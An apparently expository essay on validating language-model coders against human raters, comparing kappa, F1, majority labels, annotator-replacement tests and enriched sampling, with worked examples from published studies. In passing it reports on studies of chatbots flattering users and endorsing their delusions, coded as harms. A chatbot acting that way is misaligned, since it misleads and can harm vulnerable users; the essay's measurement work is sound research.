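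A score that is too high is one warning sign that a program has learned the errors in the human labels. The copying program has a kappa of 0.76 with the person, although two people with independent errors have only 0.46 with each other and a perfect program could reach at most 0.68. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly recommends simulating how well a reasonable human would score on a dataset, and warns that a program that scores higher may have learned the noise in the labels. This check fails if all the human raters make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then too high as well.

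This is one reason why raters need to work separately. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, treats agreement as evidence of reliability only if the raters work independently, because the agreement has to come from the written guidelines and not from conversations about particular cases. A person who sees the program's label before choosing their own is not working independently either.

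Rechecking only the disagreements can make the measures less accurate. The copying program and the person disagree on 52 messages. If an infallible judge settles all of them, the program's measured recall rises to 107/115, or 0.93, and its precision to 107/125, or 0.86, although the true values are 0.80 and 0.64. The judge corrects the person's mistakes wherever the program was right, but never looks at the 27 false alarms and 12 misses that the program and the person share.

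*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, shows both effects in a simulation. Each simulated rater is right 80% of the time, and a third rater settles disagreements between the first two. A program slightly worse than these raters had a true recall of 0.77. Its measured recall was 0.63 against the combined human labels, then 0.79 after the true answers replaced the labels it disagreed with. These figures come from a single random draw of 100 documents, so their exact values don't mean much, but the direction of the differences has a clear reason. The obvious precaution is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well.

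### Habits do more harm than slips

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation with known true labels to compare random slips with a consistent habit. They created 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and altered the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the altered labels, then tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the altered labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 versions of the coding, with kappas between coders ranging from 0 to 1, and for relationships of different strengths between feature and label.

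When the coder's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the altered ones. The mistakes had no pattern to learn, so the network mostly didn't reproduce them, and its correct answers counted as errors where the test labels were wrong. When the coder tended to overuse the rarest label, the network learned to do the same. Below a certain kappa, its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy, because it made the same mistakes as the test labels.

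The program's scores became too high when kappa between the human raters fell below a certain point, which depended on how strongly the feature predicted the label. For a very strong relationship, that point was around 0.55. For moderate and strong relationships, the scores were already too high at kappas of roughly 0.67 to 0.8, which researchers in the field consider tolerable. For a weak relationship, the scores could be too high even when kappa was above 0.8. Kappa between the raters is therefore not enough to tell whether the program's score is accurate.

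Reidsma and Carletta think such habits are common. For example, one coder may tend to hear "Yeah" as agreement, while another hears it only as a sign that someone is listening. A language model that works from a codebook has not been trained on the raters' labels, so it has less opportunity to pick up their habits. It can still pick them up if researchers give it the raters' labels as examples, or keep rewriting its instructions until its labels match the raters'. If the codebook is misleading, the model and the raters may make the same errors even if the raters' labels were never used to set up the model.

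Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for raters' habits by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If one rater regularly labels rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions, the test should detect it. The test can't help with a code that is either present or absent, because whenever two raters disagree, one has said yes and the other no, so each label always predicts the other. For these codes, researchers can compare how often each rater flags messages and read the disagreements to see whether the same kind of message recurs.

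Raters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the code. Artstein imagines two people looking for offers in 100 questions and 100 statements. "Would you like some tea?" might be an offer or a request for information, and "You need milk in your tea" might be an offer or an assertion. The two people have a respectable chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 over all 200 sentences, but only 0.06 among the questions and 0.19 among the statements. Their overall agreement comes mostly from telling questions from statements, since they can barely recognise an offer. A program that had learned only to spot questions would therefore score well against either person's labels.

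### Rating maths lessons

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows how these problems can combine in real data. It analyses ratings of maths lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in about 50 American schools. Sixty-three trained raters with a background in mathematics watched videos and used a scale from 1 to 3 to score 13 aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher explained ideas or dealt with pupils' errors. The raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent, but they still disagreed a great deal. Differences in the raters' strictness accounted for 22% of the variation in scores for teachers' explanations, while lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 12%.

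Hardy trained five programs to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts and tested them on lessons not used in training. By the usual standards, the programs did better than humans. Their weighted kappa with a human rater was higher than that between two human raters on all 13 aspects, and their Cohen's kappa was higher on nine. As the simulations suggest, this can happen because the programs were trained on ratings from many raters and could average out some of the raters' quirks.

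Hardy then asked how much of the variation in each set of ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, rather than from the lesson, the part of the lesson or the rater. The programs' advantage shrank. They did better than people on eight aspects but worse overall, with a score of 0.106 against 0.114. They scored zero on three aspects, including the quality of teachers' explanations, where people scored 0.15. The programs' transcripts did not show who was speaking, so they would have struggled to tell a teacher's explanation from a pupil's. Hardy suggests that they had picked up ways of talking that tend to go with high ratings but are not specific to good explanations. That was enough to match the human ratings of a given lesson, which raised their kappa.

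Agreement scores also did not reveal some biases. On one aspect, helping pupils to generalise from examples, all of the trained programs were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for this aspect had the top score, so the programs had very few examples of excellent teaching to learn from, and those few may have been unrepresentative. One human rater was also biased, and rated Black teachers much more harshly than White teachers, especially on clarity. A program trained and tested on this rater's labels would get a higher kappa if it reproduced the rater's bias.

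Hardy also examined ratings that other researchers had obtained from ChatGPT in 2023 for four of the aspects. These were worse than human ratings on every standard measure, so ordinary agreement scores were enough to detect the problem. The trained programs are harder to judge. Hardy estimates that one school leader who watched parts of two lessons with the programs' help could produce ratings as dependable as those of two leaders who each watched five lessons. But Hardy advises schools not to use the programs yet, even with a person checking the results.

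## How should agreement with a program be set against agreement between people?

In the last section's invented example, two people who code the same messages for loneliness have a kappa of only 0.46, so a program that reaches 0.46 with either of them is doing as well as a person. The same 0.46 would be a poor result for a code on which two people reach 0.80. Researchers therefore often use the score that people get with each other as a human benchmark for the program's score.

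### Measuring people and programs in the same way

A human benchmark requires at least two people to code the same sample independently. Researchers calculate a statistic for each pair of people, then for the program paired with each person. The people and the program have to code the same messages because some messages are harder than others.

The people and the program also have to do the same task. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) report that students checking whether deliberately flawed arguments met the team's criteria agreed at 0.71 on a form of kappa, and that a language model identifying which answer a piece of reasoning supported had an F1 of 0.952. The first figure can't serve as a benchmark for the second, because the tasks differ as well as the measures.

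Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, directly compared agreement between a model and a person with agreement between two people. The 263 comments came from people who had looked for security flaws in computer code, and the nine codes recorded such things as whether a comment named a variable or described a possible attack. Four annotators had each coded a quarter of the comments and reviewed a colleague's work. The team replaced one annotator's codes with a model's and checked whether the model's kappa with the reviewer was as high as the removed annotator's. The models' accuracy was above 75% but fell to about half of that after correction for chance, and none of the four models could reliably replace a person.

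This benchmark may have been too demanding, because the reviewers could see the annotators' codes and so did not judge independently. But the models had help that the annotators lacked. The models were given the other annotators' codes, and in the last round they coded only comments on which people had agreed.

### Does the benchmark need kappa?

Averaging F1 over pairs of people also gives a benchmark for the program's F1 against people. Kappa is F1 rescaled so that chance agreement scores 0. If the program flags about as many messages as people do, chance affects both F1 scores nearly equally, so the pairing with the higher F1 will usually have the higher kappa too.

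F1 and kappa can disagree when the program flags far more messages than people do. Suppose a code applies to 60% of messages but is so vague that each person finds only 70% of the true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Two such people have an F1 of 0.61 and a kappa of 0.15. A program that flags every message has an F1 of 0.70 with either person, which beats the human benchmark, but its kappa is 0, which falls below it.

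Chance correction also makes it easier to compare different codes. Suppose that on each of two codes, two people have an F1 of 0.75 with each other, and the program has an F1 of 0.70 with each of them. If the F1 expected by chance is 0.10 for one code, the kappas are 0.72 for the people and 0.67 for the program, so the program reaches 92% of the people's agreement beyond chance. If the F1 expected by chance is 0.55 for the other code, the kappas are 0.44 and 0.33, and the program reaches only 75%. Judged by F1 alone, the program would seem to do equally well on both codes.

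### Rating empathy in support conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* that agreement between experts is a better yardstick than F1. They took 200 text conversations between someone describing a problem and someone offering support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own framework for rating empathy, with three to nine questions. One framework used a three-point scale, two used five points and one used seven. Three communication experts, all members of the research team, and three language models independently answered all 21 questions. The team also had ratings from crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks.

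The team mainly used a weighted kappa whose penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main results, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. The correlation between these two sets of kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 when crowdworkers took the model's place.

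Agreement varied widely between questions, which the overall medians don't show. The model's kappa was higher than the middle kappa of the three expert pairs on ten questions, lower on ten and equal on one. Agreement was fairly high on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, with a kappa of 0.69 between experts and 0.86 for the model. It was lower on whether the supporter had dismissed the person's emotions, where the experts' middle kappa was 0.49 and the model's was 0.17. That result matters more than the median of 0.60 to someone who wants to find harmful replies.

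The judgement of people other than experts could also matter. On six questions, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood or cared for they felt. Their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because support seekers and crowdworkers both gave generous ratings, but the result shows that a program can match the experts without matching how the reply felt to the person who received it.

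### Three objections to F1

Kumar and colleagues also scored the ratings with F1, treating the three experts' median rating as correct. They object that F1 hides important differences in performance, depends on the number of points on the scale, and changes with the cut-off used to turn ratings into yes or no. An invented example can help separate the effects of chance correction and weighting.

Two raters score 70 conversations from 1 to 7, and each uses every score ten times. They give the same score to 22 conversations and differ by one point on the other 48, with these differences spread evenly along the scale. The average F1 over the seven scores is 0.31, which makes agreement look poor. Ordinary kappa, which also treats a one-point difference as a complete mismatch, is even lower, at 0.20. Weighted kappa, with the squared penalties that Kumar and colleagues used, is 0.91.

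F1 treats near misses like any other error, and correcting it for chance doesn't change that. The improvement comes entirely from weighting disagreements by distance. Other measures that use distance, such as the average gap between two ratings, would also show that these raters nearly agree.

F1 can also hide poor agreement on rare ratings, depending on how researchers average it. If common ratings get more weight, a program can score well while getting the rare ones wrong. If every rating gets equal weight, the rare ones have a large effect on the score, which Kumar and colleagues also criticize. A single kappa for the whole scale can hide a weak category as well, so it is safer to report each category separately. When a rare code is either present or absent, F1 for its presence avoids this problem because it ignores the many messages that neither rater flagged.

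The number of points on the scale affects F1. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on the three-point framework and 32.0 on the seven-point one. If all ratings were equally common, guessing would score about 33 and 14. Correcting for chance gives 0.46 and 0.21, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. Near misses probably explain more of it, since raters can more easily differ by one point on a longer scale. The frameworks also had different questions and conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

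F1 can vary widely with the cut-off. When Kumar and colleagues compared experts with crowdworkers on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they divided the seven-point scale. But kappa also changes with the cut-off, as the invented ratings show.

| Ratings counted as "yes" | Conversations each rater flags | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
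| 3 to 7 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 4 to 7 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5 to 7 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 6 or 7 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 7 only | 10 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Kappa varies less than F1 here, but a researcher who picked the cut-off after seeing the results could raise either measure. It is better to keep the full scale, or to choose the cut-off in advance for a practical reason. The table also shows that kappa depends on the number of categories, because no split into two categories reaches the 0.91 for the full scale.

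These objections therefore apply mostly to using F1 for rating scales. In many codebooks, a code is only present or absent, so there are no near misses and no scale to divide. For these codebooks, kappa's main advantage over F1 is that it corrects for chance agreement.

### Majority labels flatter the program

Another problem with Kumar and colleagues' comparison is that they compared the experts with each other in pairs, but compared the model with the median of all three experts. A median or majority label is usually more accurate than any one person's label because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, so it is easier for both programs and people to agree with.

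The loneliness example shows how much this can matter. One person finds 80 of the 100 lonely messages and wrongly flags 45 others. If three such people vote and their errors are independent, the majority finds about 90 and wrongly flags six or seven. The table shows the kappas of three raters who took no part in the vote.

| Rater | Kappa with one person | Kappa with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
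| Another person | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Perfect program | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Weak program | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The weak program finds only 64 of the lonely messages and wrongly flags 63 others, so it is worse than a person on both counts. But its kappa with the majority is 0.46, the same as the kappa between two people, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that the program was as good as a person. The fair comparison is with the kappa between another person and the majority, which is 0.61. F1 has the same problem, because it is 0.53 between two people but 0.65 between a person and the majority.

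The comparison can also unfairly favor the human raters. If one of the three voters is compared with the majority, their own vote counts towards it, which raises their kappa from 0.61 to 0.70. An equally good program that had no vote would look worse than this person.

We can roughly estimate how much the median label helped Kumar and colleagues' model. If the experts were interchangeable and their errors were independent, a kappa of 0.58 between them would imply that a fourth expert's ratings would correlate at about 0.68 with the average of the three. Weighted kappa is close to correlation when raters use the scale similarly, although a median is slightly less stable than an average. The model's 0.60 is therefore probably a little below what another expert would get, even though it is higher than 0.58. A supplementary table gives different kappas for the same model and type of prompt, with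 a median of 0.53 and no explanation for the difference.

The model also had more guidance than the experts. Its prompt contained detailed guidance on empathy and three example conversations with expert scores, while the experts received only a brief overview of the frameworks. Kumar and colleagues say that experts who trained together on a detailed codebook would probably agree more, so 0.58 is a low estimate of how well people can agree. None of these problems is likely to explain why the crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the model did.

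### Comparing individuals with individuals

The simplest solution is to measure the program's agreement with each person separately, then compare the average with the average agreement between pairs of people. This requires each person's labels, but many datasets contain only the combined label, so nobody can use them to work out how well a person would have done.

Another solution is to leave out one person at a time. Researchers compare that person with the others' combined labels, compare the program with the same labels, and repeat this for each person. This holds the person and the program to the same standard and prevents people's own labels from raising their scores.

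*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduces "cross-kappa", which measures agreement between two groups of people who rated the same items. The researchers collected four million judgements of facial expressions from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Cross-kappa uses only pairs with one rater from each group, and compares the rate of disagreement within these pairs to the rate expected by chance. It equals Cohen's kappa if each group has one rater and the ratings are categorical.

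A low cross-kappa could mean that the groups see the items differently, or just that the raters in each group are inconsistent. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of each group's own reliability:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / (√reliability of group 1 × √reliability of group 2)

They borrowed this normalisation from a correction for correlations that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If an unreliable study is repeated perfectly, the cross-kappa is as low as the reliability within each group, but the normalised value is 1.

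We can apply the formula to a program by treating the program as the second group. The perfect loneliness program gives the same answers every time it runs, so its reliability is 1. Dividing its kappa of 0.675 with a person by the square root of 0.46 gives 0.99. The weak program gets 0.51 if it also repeats its answers exactly. The program from the last section that copied 60% of a person's mistakes had a kappa of 0.76, which becomes 1.12. A value above 1 can indicate shared errors, but can also occur by chance in a small sample.

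A program can have a high normalised value and still be inaccurate. Suppose a program makes as many errors as a person, but makes different ones every time it runs. Its reliability would be 0.46, the same as the people's, and its normalised value would be 0.46 divided by 0.46, or 1. The average of many runs would match the average of many people, but any single run would still contain many errors. The correction also becomes unstable when people hardly agree, because it divides by a small, uncertain number.

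Wong and colleagues use their method to argue against a fixed requirement such as a kappa of 0.6. They trace this custom to a time when two graduate students with detailed guidelines typically labeled a balanced set of texts. On subjective tasks, agreement is often lower for good reasons. They cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 for toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. A fixed threshold can also mislead when a category is rare. In the loneliness example, if only 1% of messages are lonely, a perfect program has a kappa of 0.22 with a person, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject it.

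### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who have a human benchmark still have to decide how close to people a program must be. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for deciding whether a program can replace human annotators. They recommend using at least three human annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

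The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have coded the same messages, and the researchers leave out Ana. For each message, they count how many of the other two agree with Ana and how many agree with the program. If Ben, Carla and the program all flagged a message and Ana didn't, the program wins. If the program and Ana gave the same label, they tie, and a tie counts as a win for both. The researchers then calculate the share of messages the program won and the share Ana won.

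Because the program is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues recommend subtracting 0.2 from the person's share if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained but not experts, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. A significance test then checks whether the program's share is higher than the person's reduced share. The researchers repeat this for Ben and Carla, correcting for running several tests. The program passes if it beats at least half of the people.

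Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, almost all the models passed on four datasets, and none passed on two. With other prompting methods included, such as adding four labelled examples, at least one model passed on nine of the ten.

The results varied between questions about the same material, as they did for Kumar and colleagues. In one dataset, experts had answered ten questions about replies from chatbots and people to queer teenagers asking for support. All of the models passed the question about whether the replies were sensitive. On five other questions only one or two models passed, and on the remaining four none did. The models mostly struggled with questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

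The size of the head start strongly affects which programs pass. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with a head start above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. The recommended values of 0.1 to 0.2 fall between these, where the choice can decide the result. Passing therefore means that a program is good enough given how much cheaper it is, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person. The head start is largest against experts because, Calderon and colleagues reason, they are expensive and usually more reliable.

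Rare codes are a serious problem for this test. Calderon and colleagues admit that a program can pass by always choosing the most common label, because it will tie with the person on most items. For example, a program that never flags any of the 1,000 loneliness messages loses to the left-out person on about 51, where all three people flagged the message. It wins on about 44, mostly the person's false alarms, and ties on the rest. With ties counted as wins for both, the program's share of wins is 0.949 and the person's is 0.956, so even with the smallest recommended head start the program would normally pass on a sample of 100.

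Something similar happened with real data. Experts had rated news summaries for consistency on a five-point scale, and 89% of the combined ratings were 5. A small model, Mistral-v3, did much better than the other models because it also gave 5 most of the time. Across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'.

Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to give each label equal total weight, so that the few lonely messages count as much as the many ordinary ones. The gap between the person and the program that never flags anything then grows from less than 0.01 to about 0.18. The program would fail with a head start of 0.1, but a head start of 0.2 would still be larger than the gap. Anyone using the test for a rare code should therefore use the weighting, keep the head start small and also report recall.

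Calderon and colleagues also adapted the test for projects with only one expert. People with less expertise code the same items, and the researchers check whether the program or these people come closer to the expert's codes. In both this version and the main test, a program can look good simply because the people it is compared with code poorly. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the agreement between their human annotators along with the result.

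### Replacing one member of a panel

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label a common set of items, but large projects often divide the work among many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for these projects. It draws three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the program's label and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies.

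By default, a program passes if it is statistically clear that adding the program raises the panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. This avoids the problem with majority labels because the program takes one person's place. In the loneliness example, three people have an alpha of 0.46, so a program can lower alpha by up to about 0.05 and still pass. The perfect program raises alpha to 0.60. The program that never flags anything lowers it to 0.20 and fails, even though it would normally pass the unweighted alternative annotator test.

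The difference arises because alpha corrects for chance, so agreement on a frequent label adds little to it. F1 would also show that this program fails, since a program that flags nothing has an F1 of 0.

Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the program was more accurate than the people. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the programs that were better than people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better ones. Yes-or-no codes need more items than codes with several categories. Real datasets rarely have known right answers, but one set of images did. On that set, the method accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

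On 20 real datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the team's default prompt, and in 95 cases with the best prompt for each model. The dataset mattered more than the choice of prompt. On the Loneliness dataset, the human panel had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 or less with every model.

Low human agreement makes the test too easy to pass, because the allowed loss grows as people disagree more. In the simulations, a program that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This minimum only ensures that the human labels have something in common for a program to match. Its purpose differs from that of the fixed threshold of 0.6 that Wong and colleagues criticise.

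None of these comparisons can detect mistakes that the program and the people share. They also treat the average annotator as the standard, which can hide disagreement between groups. Omar and colleagues checked this with a dataset in which people from different backgrounds had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. With their best prompts, four models passed when the team drew panels from all the annotators. When the team repeated the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only one model passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latinx annotators.

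## Why do the scores change when only the sample of messages changes?

Scores can change as much when only the sample of messages changes as they did in the last section, where only the rater changed. This can happen even though the program, the people and the codebook stay the same. Moore and colleagues studied chatbot conversations that users found psychologically harmful, and they published the counts for two sets of messages chosen in different ways, so we can see this in real data.

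### One program, two sets of messages

Moore and colleagues coded 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations in the chat logs of 19 people. Some of these people had answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The team used the flags from their program, Gemini 3 Flash, to describe what happened in the logs. For example, on average across users, it flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages for claiming that the user or their ideas had grand significance.

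To check the program, the team drew 20 messages for each of the 28 codes, ten that the program had flagged (the "matches") and ten at random, for a total of 560. Three people coded every message without seeing the program's answers, and their majority vote became the reference label. The raters came from a group of seven who had all co-written the paper and knew the codebook well.

| | Random messages | Program's matches | Both together |
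|---|---|---|---|
| Program and people flag | 19 | 164 | 183 |
| Only the program flags | 30 | 86 | 116 |
| Only people flag | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Neither flags | 225 | 28 | 253 |
| Accuracy | 0.871 | 0.686 | 0.779 |
| Precision | 0.388 | 0.656 | 0.612 |
| Recall | 0.760 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| Specificity | 0.882 | 0.246 | 0.686 |
| F1 | 0.514 | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Kappa | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.566 |

Oddly, 30 of the 280 matches count as unflagged. These seem to come from four codes for which the team used a cut-off of nine instead of seven, so the team probably raised it after choosing the messages.

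The program scored much higher on the matches than on the random messages by F1, but much lower by kappa. Its F1 on the matches is high mainly because people flagged 59% of them. Flagging every match would give an F1 of 0.744, so the program's 0.788 is only a small improvement. People flagged just 9% of the random messages, where flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.164, so the program's 0.514 is a much larger improvement.

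Kappa is no fairer a guide to the program's quality on the matches. The program had flagged 250 of the 280. If it had flagged them all, kappa would have been 0 however good the flags were, because kappa depends on whether two raters divide the messages in the same way, and a program that flags every message doesn't divide them.

The kappa for all 560 messages is higher than the kappa for either half. This can't happen with F1, because the F1 for the combined counts is always between the scores for the two halves. Kappa rises because most matches deserve a flag and most random messages don't, so telling the two halves apart adds to the score. Artstein's two readers got a high score in the same way, although they could barely recognise an offer among the questions or among the statements.

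Agreement between the human raters also changed with the sample. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.555 on the random messages, 0.444 on the matches and 0.613 on both together. Moore and colleagues call the program's 0.566 comparable to the raters' 0.613, a gap of about 0.05. But the gap is 0.11 on the random messages and 0.18 on the matches, even though the program had the advantage of being compared with a majority label.

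The program also flagged too many of the random messages. It flagged 49, while the majority of human raters flagged 25. Percentages based on its flags alone are therefore probably too high, at least for some codes. For grand significance, the raters confirmed only 4 of the program's 13 flags in the sample. If that rate held throughout the logs, the true figure would be closer to 12% of chatbot messages than the program's 37.5%, though 13 flags are too few to be sure. Moore and colleagues recommend using the program only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check. For suicidal and violent thoughts, two of them read every flagged message.

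### The same three mistakes

The mix of messages also affects the scores for single codes. For each code below, the program made three false alarms and no misses on 20 messages, an accuracy of 0.85.

| Code | Both flag | Only the program flags | Neither flags | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot offers positive affirmation | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.50 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.870 | 0.70 |
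| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.824 | 0.70 |

Positive affirmation has the highest F1 and the lowest kappa. The program found all 15 affirming messages, so its three false alarms lower F1 only slightly. They lower kappa much more because only five messages lacked affirmation, and the program got three of them wrong. Flagging all 20 messages would have given an F1 of 0.857 for positive affirmation, compared with 0.519 for discouraging self-harm.

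A researcher who ranked these codes by F1 would trust the program most on affirmation, and one who ranked them by kappa would trust it least. Both would be ranking the samples as much as the program, which made the same number and kind of mistakes each time. Across the 27 codes for which kappa can be calculated, it ranges from 0 to 0.90, with an average of 0.51. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for the code about chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, but the counts in its appendix give 0.25.)

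### What changes when researchers select flagged messages

Researchers include extra flagged messages because random samples contain too few examples of rare codes. The program flagged 475 of roughly 210,000 chatbot messages as discouraging self-harm, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses testing programs that write software, describes the same problem with faults that occur in 2% of cases. A random sample of 100 contains about two faults, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

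A sample with extra flagged messages is called an enriched sample. In the original loneliness example, the program flagged 120 of 1,000 messages. If a researcher keeps all 120 and draws another 120 at random from the 880 unflagged messages, the sample will contain, on average, only about four of the 30 lonely messages that the program missed.

| Measure | All 1,000 messages | Enriched sample of 240 |
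|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Precision stays the same because it depends only on flagged messages. Recall rises because most of the misses are among the 760 messages that the researcher left out, and F1 rises with it. Specificity falls because the sample contains all 50 false alarms but only about a seventh of the messages that the program correctly left unflagged. Kappa changes little here, but it would fall towards 0 if the researcher included fewer unflagged messages.

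Choosing messages by their human labels has the opposite effect. Recall and specificity are each calculated within one human category, so changing the balance between the categories does not affect them, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, but it does change precision. Researchers can rarely sample this way, though, because they would need the human labels before choosing which messages people should label.

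Combining several codes creates another problem. Each code contributed about ten flagged messages to Moore and colleagues' matches, although the program flagged 134,628 messages in the logs for positive affirmation and only 106 for facilitating self-harm. The combined scores therefore give a rare code as much weight as a common one, but among the random messages, most flags come from common codes.

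This doesn't seem to explain why precision was 0.656 on the matches and only 0.388 on the random messages. If each code's flags had been right as often among the random messages as in its sample of 20, precision on the random messages would have been about 0.63. Something else must have made the matches easier. They may have been clearer cases than the program's typical flags, perhaps with higher scores. If so, even precision would be too high in the combined sample, although it is the one measure that enrichment should not affect.

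A kappa that depends so much on the sample is hard to carry over to other data. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer chatbots reply to excerpts from the same users' conversations. It cites the kappa of 0.566 in support of its automated rater, but that rater was GPT-5.1, not Gemini 3 Flash, and it coded replies from other chatbots. The codes may be just as easy to apply to the new replies, but the old kappa doesn't show that.

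### Weighting the sample back to the full logs

Researchers can correct for enrichment if they know how many messages the program flagged in total. They use the sample to estimate the shares of flagged and unflagged messages that people would flag. They then multiply these shares by the totals to estimate the table for the whole collection, and calculate the scores from that table.

The correction makes a large difference to a code that another study relied on. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the program's labels to model how users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusions. It reports a recall of 0.82 for chatbot messages that endorse a delusion and 0.80 for user messages, which match the figures from Moore and colleagues' enriched samples of 20.

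The sample contained 12 chatbot messages that the program had flagged, of which people confirmed nine, and eight that it had not flagged, of which people flagged two. In the full logs, the program flagged 59,822 chatbot messages and left 149,704 unflagged. If the sample's proportions held there, about 44,900 of the flagged messages and 37,400 of the unflagged ones would be delusional. The program would then have found 44,900 of 82,300 delusional messages, a recall of 0.55. The table gives the results for both kinds of message.

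| Measure | Chatbot messages, sample | Chatbot messages, weighted | User messages, sample | User messages, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The weighted figures are very uncertain because each estimate of the misses comes from only eight unflagged messages, two of which expressed a delusion. The true share of unflagged messages that express a delusion could plausibly be from 3% to 65%, which puts the program's recall on chatbot messages between 0.3 and 0.9. A recall of 0.82 is possible, but the sample provides little evidence for it.

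The sample gives even less information about recall for rare codes. The program's recall for discouraging self-harm was 1.000 because people flagged none of the ten sampled messages that it had not flagged. If the program actually missed one in every 1,000 unflagged messages, the logs would contain about 209 misses and roughly 330 correct flags, for a recall of 0.61. A sample of ten unflagged messages would still have a 99% chance of containing no misses.

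Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, handled this problem more cautiously. They had a language model sort passages from online platforms' terms and conditions into categories of prohibited content, then checked 60 passages that it had categorized and 15 that it had not. The model had categorized every passage in the sample that the human annotator thought belonged in some category, so recall was again 1. They call this weak evidence because it depends on only 15 uncategorized passages, and they say their scores describe the sample and not the full collection.

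A better design includes more messages from the range of scores where the program is most likely to be wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) does this in a search of police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. It samples most heavily from reports that the model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95. It then weights each report by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a report with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 reports.

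*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests how much a design like this helps, using a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with businesses. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weighting the results gave nearly the same average recall as random sampling (0.951 against 0.952), but the recall estimates varied much less from sample to sample, with a spread of 0.014 instead of 0.034. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

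When combining groups, it is safest to weight the counts first and then calculate the score, because averaging the groups' kappas would not give the kappa for the whole collection. In Moore and colleagues' data, for example, no average of 0.448 and 0.264 could produce 0.566, which is higher than both.

### Weighting can flatter a program too

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time, partly with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task fully, partially or not at all. To check these labels, they each coded 300 conversations, 100 with each label, without seeing the labels. They could skip conversations that weren't in English.

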